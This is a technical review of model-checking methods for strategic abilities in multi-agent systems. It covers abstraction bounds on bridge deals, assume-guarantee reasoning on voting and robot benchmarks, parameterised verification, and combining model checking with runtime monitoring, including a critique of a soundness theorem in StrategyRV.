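| Deal | Lowest ranks merged | States | Bounds agree | Total time, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards, random | none | 15,190,971 | 100% | 138 s |
| 5 cards, random | two | 9,124,109 | 75% | about 1,120 s |
| 5 cards, random | three | 6,223,840 | 0% | about 930 s |
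| 6 cards, chosen | none | 70,094,091 | yes | 4,524 s |
| 6 cards, chosen | three | 6,925,594 | yes | about 1,960 s |
| 6 cards, chosen | four | 1,420,924 | no | about 1,740 s |

On the five-card deals, abstraction lost answers, and generating two merged models took about eight times as long as generating the full one. Abstraction helped on the six-card deal, where checking time fell from 745 to 20 seconds and total time fell by more than half. Kurpiewski's statement that abstraction can save an order of magnitude therefore holds for checking time but not for total time.

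The strongest argument for abstraction is the real 52-card deck, which was out of reach without it. Kurpiewski kept the ranks from ace to ten, merged the rest, and checked positions with one to five cards left per hand. The bounds matched on 80%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 20% of the deals respectively. Even with one card each, when nobody has a choice, a fifth of the deals stayed undecided, presumably because merging the low ranks removes the information about which of two low cards wins. Still, every conclusive answer is correct for the full deck.

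### Castles, and how the benchmark affects the comparison

Castles is the natural test for DominoDFS because the fixpoint bounds don't suit it. The formula is true if the workers of castles 1 and 2 can together defeat castle 3. Kurpiewski compared DominoDFS with MCMAS and SMC, an experimental tool that searches for uniform strategies in partly unfolded models. Times are in seconds, with a limit of four hours.

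| Workers at castles 1, 2, 3 | DominoDFS | SMC | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 184 | 12,898 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 25 | 6,731 | timeout |
| 2, 2, 1 | 25 | 4,923 | timeout |
| 2, 2, 2 | 160 | timeout | timeout |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2,688 | timeout | timeout |
| 3, 3, 2 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

DominoDFS was clearly the fastest, but it handled only two more workers than SMC, and its time grew by a factor of 17 from six workers to seven. Jamroga and colleagues analysed six configurations by hand and found that the workers had this ability in all of them. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how fast a tool finds a strategy that exists. A depth-first search can stop as soon as it finds one, but it must try every choice it hasn't pruned before it can answer "no".

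This difference can be very large. Jamroga and colleagues ran MCMAS on a voting model with three voters, one coercer and 3,375 states. MCMAS rejected a false claim about a voter's ability in 0.04 seconds, but had not confirmed a true claim about the coercer after 48 hours. The bounds settled each claim in under a second. They therefore improve on exact checking mainly when the claim is true.

### Three-valued abstraction and refinement

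Francesco Belardinelli, Angelo Ferrando, Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano, in various combinations and with other colleagues, have worked on a related approach that uses a three-valued logic, in which a formula is true, false or undefined. A result of true or false also holds for the original problem.

Some of this work approximates what agents can see. The program merges states that look alike until it has a model with full information, whose states it can label by working backwards. If the verdict is undefined, it splits some of the merged states and tries again. Another part approximates what agents remember. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a partial algorithm that replaces perfect recall with bounded recall. If remembering the last two steps gives no verdict, the program can try three. Because the underlying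 problem is undecidable, no such procedure can reach a verdict on every input. All five researchers together applied three-valued abstraction to Strategy Logic, in which formulas can name and compare strategies. In that work they approximate the model, and the agents have full information.

| Method | What it approximates | Which answers are reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast lower bound | the formula, by demanding known and recomputable success | yes |
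| Full-information upper bound | what the agents can see | no |
| May/must abstraction | the model | yes in the lower model, no in the upper |
| Three-valued information abstraction | what the agents can see | yes and no, unless undefined |
| Three-valued bounded recall | what the agents remember | yes and no, unless undefined |
| Partial-order reduction | nothing | yes and no |
| DominoDFS | nothing, since it only prunes the search | yes and no, for goals Fp |

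When the three-valued methods return "unknown", they can be refined and run again, though this requires a larger model or a longer memory. The fixpoint bounds can't be refined this way, and in the bridge experiments a person has to choose how many ranks to merge. The extra truth value adds little computation. Jamroga and colleagues showed that checking with many truth values reduces to ordinary two-valued checking, that the work grows only linearly with the number of values, and that may/must abstraction is a special case of their framework.

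## Avoiding the model of the whole system

The bounds, merged states and pruned searches described so far work on a model that contains every agent, so each new voter multiplies its size. Three other approaches avoid building that model. Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces most of the system with a summary of how it can affect one agent. Local models keep only the states of one agent. Parameterised verification checks a few identical agents and proves that the result holds for any number of them. In all three, an ordinary model checker does the final search.

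### Checking one agent at a time

*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) describes each agent by a module. A module has state variables, which the agent controls, and input variables, which it can only read. For example, a voter controls the variables for her vote and for what she reports to a coercer, and reads his decision whether to punish her. A strategy can depend only on the agent's local states, so every strategy is uniform.

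Suppose each member i of coalition C has a goal ψᵢ of its own. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- For every member i, Mᵢ | Aᵢ ⊨ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψᵢ
- For every member i, Nᵢ ⊨ Aᵢ
- Therefore M₁ | … | Mₙ ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(all the ψᵢ together)

The bar joins modules into one system, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Aᵢ is the assumption, a module that stands in for agent i's surroundings. Nᵢ is the real surroundings, all the modules within a chosen distance k of agent i. Two modules are at distance 1 if one of them reads a variable of the other. In the voting model, the coercer is at distance 1 from each voter, and the other voters are at distance 2.

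The first premise is an ordinary model-checking problem with one agent and a small environment. The second requires every run of the real surroundings to match some run of the assumption on the variables in the assumption. The match ignores repeated states, because a neighbour may take many steps that agent i never observes. The goals therefore can't contain the next-step operator.

Finding a good assumption is the hard part. *STV+AGR* automates this step by joining all the modules close to agent i and hiding every variable that agent i does not read. It also deletes the modules' inputs, except those that agent i controls. A neighbour that waited for a signal from a distant agent can now act as if the signal might come at any time. The assumption therefore allows every behaviour of the real surroundings, and possibly more, so a strategy that succeeds against it also succeeds in the real system.

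The local strategies can be combined into a coalition strategy without conflict, because each prescribes actions for a different agent based on that agent's own state. If all members follow their strategies, every run of the whole system looks to each member i like a run of Mᵢ | Aᵢ, so it satisfies every member's goal ψᵢ.

The argument is not circular, even though coalition members may appear in each other's surroundings, because the second premise covers everything a partner could do, whether or not the partner follows its strategy.

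The rule is sound for agents with perfect recall as well as for memoryless ones. With perfect recall, the general problem is undecidable, but applying the rule only requires solving smaller problems, each involving one agent's view. These are decidable, though still EXP-complete.

### Goals that do not split

If a premise fails, the answer is "unknown", since the coalition may still have a strategy that the rule doesn't detect. Mikulski and colleagues show this with two trains that share a tunnel. A controller's light is red, green for train 1 or green for train 2, and a train needs its own green light both to enter and to leave. The goal is for each train to pass through the tunnel again and again.

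The trains can achieve this together by taking turns. After leaving the tunnel, each returns to the queue only when the light is green for the other. But the rule can't prove this, because train 1's half of the goal would have to hold whatever train 2 does, and train 2 might stop in the tunnel forever. Changing the assumption doesn't help, because any assumption must allow for everything train 2 could do, including moves it would never make under the joint strategy.

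Mikulski and colleagues also give a slightly different goal that the rule can prove, that the light turns green for each train again and again. They make each train responsible for the other's green light, which it can ensure by staying out of the queue until the other has had its turn. The rule's success can therefore depend on which agent gets which part of the goal, and a person has to choose this assignment.

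A second rule divides the coalition into groups and checks each group's joint strategy. It can prove the original goal when both trains are in one group. Mikulski and colleagues prove that the rule is complete, but concede that it is complete only in a weak sense, because their proof puts the whole coalition in one group and all its opponents in the assumption, which recreates the original problem.

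*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) warns against combining local success probabilities when goals involve chance. In its example, two agents can each reach a goal with probability 0.9, yet no run reaches both goals.

Their own definitions rule this example out. Each agent must achieve its goal with probability at least 0.9 whatever the other does, including when the other follows its own strategy. Each goal then fails with probability at most 0.1, so both succeed with probability at least 0.8. The warning against multiplying the probabilities is still correct, because the product, 0.81, is higher than this guaranteed minimum. The warning matters more for larger coalitions. With ten agents at 0.9 each, the failures could be spread so that one goal fails on every run, which makes the guaranteed joint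 probability zero.

Jamroga and colleagues propose first using the rule to find local strategies that are certain to reach suitable local goals. The program then fixes these strategies and computes the probability of reaching the overall goal. This step no longer searches for a coalition strategy, but it again needs a model of the whole system, with the coalition's choices already fixed. They report no experiments.

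### Measurements on voters and robots

*STV+AGR* tests the rule on the voting model with two candidates, one coercer and a growing number of voters. The formula is

⟨⟨voter 1⟩⟩G(¬punished₁ ∨ voted₁ = 1)

or: voter 1 has a strategy which guarantees that she never suffers punishment unless she has voted for candidate 1. The tool checked it by depth-first search for a strategy and by the fixpoint bounds. The bounds returned "yes" wherever they finished. Times are in seconds.

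| Voters | Whole system: states | Transitions | Search | Bounds | Split system: states | Transitions | Search | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 2,216 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 161 | 528 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 12,167 | 127,558 | under 0.1 | 0.8 | 1,127 | 7,830 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 4 | about 279,000 | 6.73 million | out of memory | out of memory | 7,889 | 108,000 | under 0.1 | 0.8 |
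| 5 | out of memory | – | – | – | about 55,200 | 1.45 million | under 0.1 | 11 |

These counts fit formulas that the tool paper does not state. With V voters, the whole system has 23^V states and the split system has 23 × 7^(V−1). For three voters, that gives 23³ = 12,167 and 23 × 7² = 1,127.

The number 23 also follows from the description of the modules, by counting the situations that one voter and the coercer's decision about her can be in. There are 7 before he decides (the start, two possible votes, and each vote either shown or withheld), 8 after he decides but before she registers the decision, and 8 after she registers it.

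Splitting thus lowers the base of the exponential from 23 to 7, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of voters. For eight voters, the formulas give about 78 billion states for the whole system and 19 million for the split one, a reduction by a factor of about 4,000. As the number of voters grows, however, splitting lets a given amount of memory handle only about 60% more of them. Transitions grow faster than states, by a factor of about 13 per voter in the split system, so with eight voters it would have more than three billion transitions.

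The state counts in a second set of measurements match the formulas. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, ran the same benchmark on a server with 991 gigabytes of memory, using a simplified coercer as the assumption. They built the whole model for five voters, with 6.43 million states, but could not check it within two hours. The split version took 135 seconds for six voters, with 386,000 states, and timed out at seven. Although the computer was much larger, each method reached only one more voter.

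This benchmark is an easy case for the rule. The coalition has one member, so there is no goal to divide and no strategies to join. The winning strategy is also obvious, because the formula stays true if voter 1 votes for candidate 1. The experiment therefore measures the reduction in model size, but gives little evidence about hard searches or coalitions with several members.

The factory experiments by Mikulski and colleagues are a better test of coalitions. Robots carry packages from a production line to a storage area, and the goal is that all of them keep some energy until at least one package arrives. This goal does not divide directly into a separate goal for each robot. The researchers guessed that robot 1 has enough energy to deliver a package alone, and gave it the delivery as its goal. The other robots' goal was to keep their energy above zero forever, although the original goal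 requires this only until the first delivery.

| Robots, locations, starting energy | Whole system: states | Bounds | Split system: states | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | unknown, 0.6 s | 1,356 | yes, under 0.01 s |
| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | unknown, 13 s | 9,116 | yes, 0.5 s |
| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | timeout | 27,000 | yes, 3 s |
| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | 440,000 | yes, 58 s |
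| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | 520,000 | timeout |

In the first two rows, splitting saves time and also changes the answer from "unknown" to "yes". The answer changes because the bounds work fairly well for single agents but poorly for coalitions, and the rule replaces one question about a coalition with several about single agents. Both methods are incomplete, but together they settle more cases here than one of them does alone.

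In another experiment, the robots had to work in pairs because none could cover the whole distance alone. The researchers used the rule for groups, treating each pair as a group. Depth-first search took 0.36 seconds for six robots, whereas the whole model ran out of memory at four. With eight robots, even the split version timed out. The bounds were inconclusive in every configuration, as one would expect when each group still has two members.

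### Keeping only one agent's states

An assumption still describes the surroundings as a separate module. In *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim (2025) go further and keep only the local states of the agent whose ability is being verified. In their voting model, a voter has nine local states, however many other voters there are.

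The surroundings survive only in the transitions between these states:

- There is a step from l to l′ by event α if, in some run of the whole system, the agent stays in l while others act, and α then takes it to l′.
- There is a waiting loop at l if the others can go on acting in a cycle forever while the agent stays in l.
- There is a blocking loop at l if the agents' choices can fail to fit together, so that no event is possible.

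The loops are necessary for soundness. Without them, a program could wrongly report that an agent will reach its goal when the other agents can keep it waiting forever.

Ordinary backward labelling is reliable on this small model, even though it fails on the global model under imperfect information. The agent can distinguish exactly its own local states, so a program that picks one choice for each of them produces a uniform strategy. If the program labels l as a state from which the agent can achieve Fp, Gp or r U p, the agent has a strategy that works from every global state in which its local state is l. If the program does not label l, the answer is "unknown".

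The conference paper's proof for Fp contains a slip. As written, the proof adds a local state to the labelled set if any transition from that state leads into the set. For example, a voter may be waiting for the coercer's decision and recording the outcome. One transition leads to "not punished", so she would seem able to avoid punishment, although the coercer decides. In his dissertation, Kurpiewski corrects the condition by requiring that the agent have a choice for which every possible event leads into the set.

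The method handles only single agents, and its goals may contain only that agent's own propositions. In the published voting model, "punished" is a proposition of the coercer. The method therefore can't check the natural goal ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G¬punished unless the modeller adds a record of the punishment to the voter's states. Kurpiewski and colleagues plan to extend the method to coalitions and to goals that the agent can't observe.

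A program also has to find the transitions, which depend on the whole system. The researchers use a second model checker, UPPAAL, for this, because projecting the full global model onto one agent would require building the model they want to avoid. Engineers normally use UPPAAL for real-time systems. For each possible step from l to l′, a script generates a query, and UPPAAL checks whether some run of the system contains that step. The strategy checker STV then works on the finished local model.

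UPPAAL can stop as soon as it finds a suitable run, but it has to explore all the relevant global states to establish that none exists. The researchers reduced this work by giving voter 1 priority over the other voters, which removes most of the possible orders of the voters' moves. The order doesn't affect the result because voters interact only with the coercer. This reduction relies on a person's analysis of the protocol.

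The tested formula was ⟨⟨voter 1⟩⟩F(she has voted for candidate 1 and not handed over a receipt). Times are in seconds, and each step had a two-hour limit.

| Voters | Build global model | Check it | Build local model | Check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 6.5 | under 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 6.6 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 30 | 6.9 | under 0.01 |
| 5 | 36 | 2,659 | 8.7 | under 0.01 |
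| 6 | 1,206 | timeout | 29 | under 0.01 |
| 7 | timeout | – | 281 | under 0.01 |
| 8 | timeout | – | 4,046 | under 0.01 |
| 9 | timeout | – | timeout | – |

Checking the local model takes almost no time, but the time needed to build it still grows exponentially with the number of voters. The complete method handled up to eight voters, compared with five for the global model. For two to four voters, building the local model took longer than building the global one.

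Allowing voters to change their votes makes the global model much larger, and the checker could then handle only two voters. The local model, however, took about 19 seconds to build for any number of voters from two to nine, and under a minute for 50. Kurpiewski and colleagues attribute this speed to UPPAAL quickly finding waiting loops, in which voters keep changing their votes. Without revoting, there are no such loops, and UPPAAL has to explore a large part of the system to confirm that.

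If the other voters can revote forever before voter 1 casts her ballot, she can't guarantee that she ever votes. The reported answer "true" therefore seems to require the assumption that every voter eventually gets a turn.

The model for 50 voters is impressively large, but the voters in this protocol don't interact. The ability being verified is also trivial, as in the experiment with *STV+AGR*, because voter 1 reaches her goal as soon as she votes for candidate 1. Neither experiment shows how the methods perform when voters coordinate or when the agent has to plan several moves ahead.

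### Any number of identical agents

Verifying a property for a system with 50 voters does not prove that it holds with 51. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) defines parameterised verification as verifying a system of identical instances regardless of their number. The usual approach is to look for a cutoff, a number c such that a property holds for every number of agents if it holds for all systems with up to c agents.

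Suppose n identical robots share one charging point. A robot can drive onto the point when the point is free, and can leave later. The property to verify is that no two robots are ever on the point together. With two robots there are three reachable states: the point is free, robot 1 is on it, or robot 2 is on it. None of them violates the property.

Checking these three states also rules out a violation for every larger number of robots. Suppose a run with n robots ended with robots i and j both on the point. If we delete all the other robots' moves, the remaining moves still form a possible run, because each robot drove on only when the point was free, and removing other robots can't make it occupied. So a system of just two robots could also reach a violation. But none of its three states is a violation, so the cutoff is 2.

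The argument assumes that the other robots can only block moves, not enable them. It fails for the lock that Hinrichs and colleagues studied, which is safe with two processes but not with three. The third process's move lets the second one in, so the rest of the run is impossible without it. Checking small systems therefore cannot replace a proof that a cutoff exists.

Symmetry also reduces the number of cases to check. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* considers robots on a track and the property that a robot which has halted knows that every other robot is in the goal region. With 100 robots, this property covers 9,900 ordered pairs. Because the robots are identical, a model checker needs to check it only for robots 1 and 2.

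Symmetry reduces the number of formulas to check, but not the number of agents in the model, and a formula's truth can depend on that number. For example, the claim that robot 1 has a strategy to eventually reach the charging point is true if robot 1 is alone, but false if there are two robots, because the other may occupy the point first and never leave.

### Which systems have cutoffs

No algorithm can solve the problem for all systems of identical agents. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen published the first such undecidability result in 1986. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, therefore identify three classes of systems, which differ in how the agents interact, and give a procedure for finding cutoffs in each. Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, summarises results of this kind for properties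 about time and knowledge:

| How agents interact | What is known about cutoffs |
|---|---|
| All agents act at every step | A procedure always finds one |
| Agents act at their own pace and can broadcast to all | A sound and complete technique finds them |
| As in the row above, and single agents also interact with the environment | A procedure finds one if the environment never blocks such an interaction when there is only one agent |

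The procedure in the last row takes exponential time, but only linear time in the size of the agent's description if each interaction is possible in just one state of the environment.

These results exclude the next-step operator because formulas that contain it can be used to count the agents. If a property can depend on the exact number of agents, a result for small systems may not hold for large ones.

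Researchers disagree somewhat about how widely the approach applies. Kouvaros sees "strong empirical evidence" that real systems have cutoffs, and notes that known exceptions often involve impractical cycles whose number of repetitions depends on the exact number of agents. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes verification of systems with any number of instances as impossible "for all but the simplest models". The two views are compatible because a system may have a cutoff that nobody knows how to find, although only a proven cutoff is useful to an engineer.

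Where the conditions hold, the approach can verify systems well beyond toy examples. MCMAS-P, an extension of MCMAS, verified for any number of robots the algorithms that swarms use to gather in one place or forage. Related methods compute the largest proportion of faulty robots that a swarm can tolerate.

Most of this work concerns what agents do or know. *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) extends it to what agents can bring about. Each agent follows one of a few templates. Its next state depends on its own state and action and on which actions the other agents perform, but not on which agents perform them or how many. A formula can then state that every agent of some type has a strategy to achieve a given goal, whatever the number of agents.

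In this setting, agents see only their own local states and have no memory. Giving them full information would make model checking undecidable, because they could then tell how many other agents there are, although full information makes model checking easier when the number of agents is fixed. Even with a fixed number of agents, model checking is undecidable if they have partial information and perfect recall.

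Even with these restrictions, the general problem is undecidable. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove this by encoding broadcast protocols, in which one process sends a message and all the others receive it. They then consider a class of systems based on mutual exclusion, in which one agent at a time can take a shared resource. For this class they use counter abstraction, which records roughly how many agents are in each local state, but not which ones. An ordinary check of that single abstract model determines whether the formula holds for every number of agents. Their example is a tunnel with a controller and any number of trains of different priorities.

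*Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2025) addresses the related question of whether one player has a strategy that wins against any number of opponents. It compares three algorithms for answering this question and describes such games as one of the few game frameworks in parameterised verification.

The approach also extends to agents that each have infinitely many states. Bertrand and Ghorpade (2026), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, study algorithms in which any number of processes can go through any number of rounds. They prove that verification is undecidable even for simple properties, so no checker can finish on every input. They also translate each problem into one about a system with finitely many counters, which existing symbolic model checkers can work on. They prove that the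 translation preserves the answer, so any answer a checker gives holds for all numbers of processes and rounds.

Data can also make the problem undecidable. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* considers identical agents that store values from an infinite domain in registers. One version of the problem is undecidable even when the system has two shared registers and each agent has two of its own.

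## Model checking before deployment, monitoring during operation

Approximations, assume-guarantee rules and cutoffs are all used to settle a property before the system runs. A monitor can add facts that only become available during execution, such as the agents' actual choices. Researchers have divided the work between model checker and monitor in two ways. In the first, the model checker settles some subformulas and the monitor checks the rest on a real run. In the second, the model checker proves the whole property under assumptions about the environment, and the monitor checks those assumptions.

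### Splitting the formula

In StrategyRV, the tool that implements *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone split the formula. The tool is meant for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, for whom model checking is undecidable in general. It looks for parts of the model in which the coalition can tell all the states apart, because model checking is decidable there.

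The method for finding these parts comes from Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, who illustrate it with a Mars rover and a mechanic. A cut-down version of that mission is enough to show every step:

| State | Who chooses | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | mechanic | arm checked, mast checked, or over |
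| arm checked | rover | site, or over |
| mast checked | rover | site, or over |
| site (the only state where "photo" is true) | nobody | over |
| over | nobody | over |

The rover cannot tell "arm checked" from "mast checked". With r for the rover, the formula is

⟨⟨r⟩⟩X⟨⟨r⟩⟩X photo

or: the rover can guarantee that, one step from now, it will be able to guarantee a photo at the step after. This is false in the start state, because the mechanic can end the mission at once. StrategyRV treats the formula as follows:

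1. The program moves all negations inward until they apply only to single propositions, then replaces each negated proposition with a new one. For ¬photo it would add a proposition "nophoto", true wherever "photo" is false. This formula has no negations and stays as it is.
2. It looks for sets of states with full information. Whenever the rover confuses two states in a set, the program makes two copies of the set and deletes one of the two states from each. Here one copy keeps "arm checked" and the other keeps "mast checked".
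3. It turns each copy into two sub-models. Moves into a deleted state now lead to a sink, a state that the run never leaves. In the negative sub-model no proposition is true in the sink, and in the positive sub-model every proposition is.
4. MCMAS checks the subformulas in both sub-models, from the inside out. In the copy that keeps "arm checked", ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X photo is true in that state, because the rover can drive to the site. The program labels the state with a new proposition, "able". MCMAS then checks ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X able, which is false in every original state of both sub-models.
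5. The program puts "able" in place of the settled subformula, which gives ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X able. It then strips the remaining coalition operator and keeps X able.
6. It generates monitors for X able and runs them on an actual execution.

A "yes" in a negative sub-model also holds in the full model, because the coalition succeeds even when leaving the sub-model counts as the worst possible outcome. A "no" in a positive sub-model also holds in the full model, because the coalition fails even when leaving counts as the best possible outcome. Step 1 is necessary because an ordinary ¬photo would be true in the negative sink, so the sink would no longer be the worst case. The "yes" also depends on the objective reading of ability. Under the subjective reading, the rover's strategy would also have to work from "mast checked", so deleting that state would not be safe.

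A monitor has three verdicts. It returns "true" if every infinite continuation of the observed run satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise:

| Run observed so far | Verdict on X able |
|---|---|
| start | unknown |
| start, arm checked | true |
| start, over | false |

The continuations include sequences that the model rules out. A monitor for F photo therefore still returns "unknown" after the rover has reached "over", although no photo can follow. Ferrando and Malvone plan to use the model checker's results to predict such outcomes.

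StrategyRV needs two monitors because each sub-model produces its own version of the label "able". The negative sub-model may miss states where the subformula is true, so its labels are safe for a verdict of "true". The positive sub-model may label too many of its states, so its labels are used for a verdict of "false". If the first monitor doesn't return "true" and the second doesn't return "false", the tool returns "unknown".

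### What one run shows about the model

StrategyRV returns "true" for a false formula on the run from "start" to "arm checked". The run succeeded because the mechanic happened to cooperate, but the formula requires the rover to succeed whatever the mechanic does. The program dropped that requirement when it removed the coalition operator.

Ferrando and Malvone are explicit about this. They prove that a satisfied run shows only that all the agents together can reach the goal, and that a violated run shows only that the goal is not guaranteed whatever anyone does. With Ag for the set of all agents and ∅ for the empty coalition, the possible evidence about ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ looks like this:

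| Evidence | What it settles | What follows for coalition A |
|---|---|---|
| every run satisfies ψ | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is true | A can guarantee ψ |
| one run satisfies ψ | ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ψ is true | nothing, unless A contains every agent |
| one run violates ψ | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is false | nothing, unless A is empty |
| no run satisfies ψ | ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ψ is false | A cannot guarantee ψ |

A monitor that watches one execution can supply evidence for only the two middle rows. The 2021 procedure by Ferrando and Malvone uses the two outer rows. It finds and labels sub-models in the same way, but then checks the remaining formula on the full model. It first replaces the coalition operators with "on all runs" and answers "yes" if the result is true. Then it replaces them with "on some run" and answers "no" if the result is false. Both answers apply to the original coalition.

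Ferrando and Malvone defend the monitoring version with the example of a robot swarm whose members all want "the system works properly" to be true. Full cooperation is a reasonable assumption there, but it reduces the question to whether some run reaches the goal. An ordinary model checker can answer that, and imperfect information does not make it harder. Monitoring is more useful if the model is too large to search, or if engineers doubt that the real system behaves like the model. In the second case, the run is evidence about the system itself, which no check of the model can provide.

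### The error in the soundness theorem

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 1, is stronger than these two results justify. According to the theorem, if the procedure returns anything other than "unknown", the all-agents version of the formula is true if and only if the answer was "true".

The proof for the answer "false" starts from a run that violates the goal. It correctly concludes that ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is false, but then uses this to conclude that ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ψ is false too. The second step is invalid because the empty coalition is the weakest one, and a larger coalition may be able to guarantee ψ even when the empty coalition cannot.

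The rover mission is a counterexample to the theorem. The run from "start" to "over" violates X able, so the procedure returns "false". The theorem then implies that the rover and the mechanic together cannot achieve X able, but they can if the mechanic checks the arm. The theorem fails in the same way in any state with two successors, only one of which satisfies p, if the coalition in the formula does not control the choice between them. A run into the successor that does not satisfy p violates Xp, yet all the agents together can achieve Xp.

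The other half of the theorem still holds, so if the answer is "true", the all-agents version is true. Subformulas that MCMAS settled keep their own coalitions. In the example, a "true" answer therefore means that the rover and the mechanic can together reach a state where the rover alone can get its photo.

The positive sub-model also makes the answer "false" more useful than one would expect from the faulty proof. If the original coalition could achieve the whole formula from the start state, the formula would also be true there in the positive sub-model, where the coalition can do at least as much. The program would have replaced the whole formula with a new proposition that is true in the first state of every run, and the monitor could not have reported a violation. So whenever the procedure returns "false", the original coalition lacks the ability, and the model checker had enough information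 to establish this before the run began.

The static half of StrategyRV therefore supplies every reliable answer about the original coalition. It proves that the answer is yes if the formula is true at the start of a negative sub-model, and no if the formula is false at the start of a positive sub-model. Monitoring the run adds the weaker result about all the agents.

In the later paper *Give Me a Hand*, Ferrando and Malvone restate the two one-way results about satisfied and violated runs. They leave out the erroneous "if and only if" but don't mention the error. They also identify the change of coalition as the main limitation of the approach.

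### Results on random models

Ferrando and Malvone tested StrategyRV on randomly generated models, 10,000 for each level of imperfect information. The levels ranged from 0%, where every agent can tell all states apart, to 100%, where no agent can tell any apart. The tool returned "true" or "false" in more than 80% of cases, with no relevant difference between the levels.

Many of the verdicts in that figure may concern the all-agents version of the formula instead of the one the user entered. At 100%, each sub-model keeps a single original state, so MCMAS has almost nothing to check and most of the conclusive answers must come from the monitors. The 2021 procedure was conclusive on almost 80% of its own random models, also 10,000 per level. Adding a monitor therefore did not clearly increase the number of answers, and it made some of them weaker.

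Near full information, about 70% of the running time went into static checking, because there was only one large sub-model to check. With no information, about 90% went into monitoring, because the program had to generate and run monitors for many tiny sub-models.

The number of sub-models can grow exponentially. Because the program must delete one state from each pair of look-alike states, ten pairs give 1,024 sub-models. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the assumption that there are never more sub-models than states, which contradicts the paper's discussion of the experiments. The stated worst-case complexity, 2EXPTIME, is still correct, because repeating a doubly exponential task exponentially many times still takes doubly exponential time. Generating a monitor can also take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula.

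Ferrando and Malvone tested on random models and say that no realistic benchmark existed for models of this kind. They don't expect substantially different results on realistic systems, but their tests only weakly support this, since they also say that the success rate depends on the shape of the model. In the largest case they describe, a mission with several rovers and mechanics, the 2021 procedure took about ten minutes on a model with 300 states. The original mission, with eleven states, took 0.2 seconds. It shows that the method can solve a case that requires memory, because the rover passes through the same place before and after it takes a picture and must move on only the second time.

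### Watching whether the coalition cooperates

A monitor could give more information about a coalition if it checked the agents' choices as well as the outcome. In *Towards a Coalition Refinement Approach in the Strategic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando (2023) proposes this for the decidable cases. A model checker finds winning strategies for the coalition, and a monitor then checks whether each member follows one of them.

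If a member deviates, the goal is no longer guaranteed. The system can switch to a fail-safe behaviour, and the designers can verify it again with a different coalition. Suppose three drones can search an area together, and the monitor finds that one keeps returning to base. The designers would then check whether the other two can search the area without it.

This avoids StrategyRV's difficulty with coalitions. The model checker has already proved that, in the model, the strategy guarantees the goal if every coalition member follows it, whatever the other agents do. Monitoring only has to check whether the members are following it. Ferrando presents this as a plan, without an implementation. Engineers would still have to record every action and map the states of the running software to states of the model, partly by hand. The rule for revising the coalition, which Ferrando considers the hardest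 part, is also unresolved.

### Monitoring assumptions about the environment

The other way to divide the work follows the scheme of Hinrichs and colleagues. For autonomous systems, the monitored assumption is usually about the environment. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applies the scheme to programs that choose actions by reasoning about their beliefs and goals.

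The model checker runs the agent's actual program and feeds it perceptions. Without assumptions, the checker has to try every combination of perceptions at every step. An automatic cruise control with four possible perceptions (the road is safe, the driver is accelerating, the driver is braking, the car is at the speed limit) can receive 16 combinations. The assumption that the driver accelerates only when the road is safe removes four of them.

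Engineers write such assumptions in a small language with three kinds of constraint:

- A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds, as in the example of the driver.
- A "before" constraint fixes an order. The car must have perceived the driver accelerating before it perceives that it has reached the speed limit.
- A "cause" constraint links an action to its effect. If a rover commands its camera mast to open, it next perceives that the mast is open.

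A compiler turns this description into both an environment for the model checker and a monitor for the running system. This reduces the risk that the assumption monitored during operation differs from the one used in the proof.

| Case | Without assumptions | With assumptions | Average monitoring time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | about 0.5 ms |
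| Simulated Curiosity rover | out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s | about 0.68 ms |

The monitor's time per event did not grow over runs of up to about 500 events, and the monitor barely changed memory use. The savings in model checking come entirely from leaving some situations unverified, so they are justified only to the extent that the assumptions hold.

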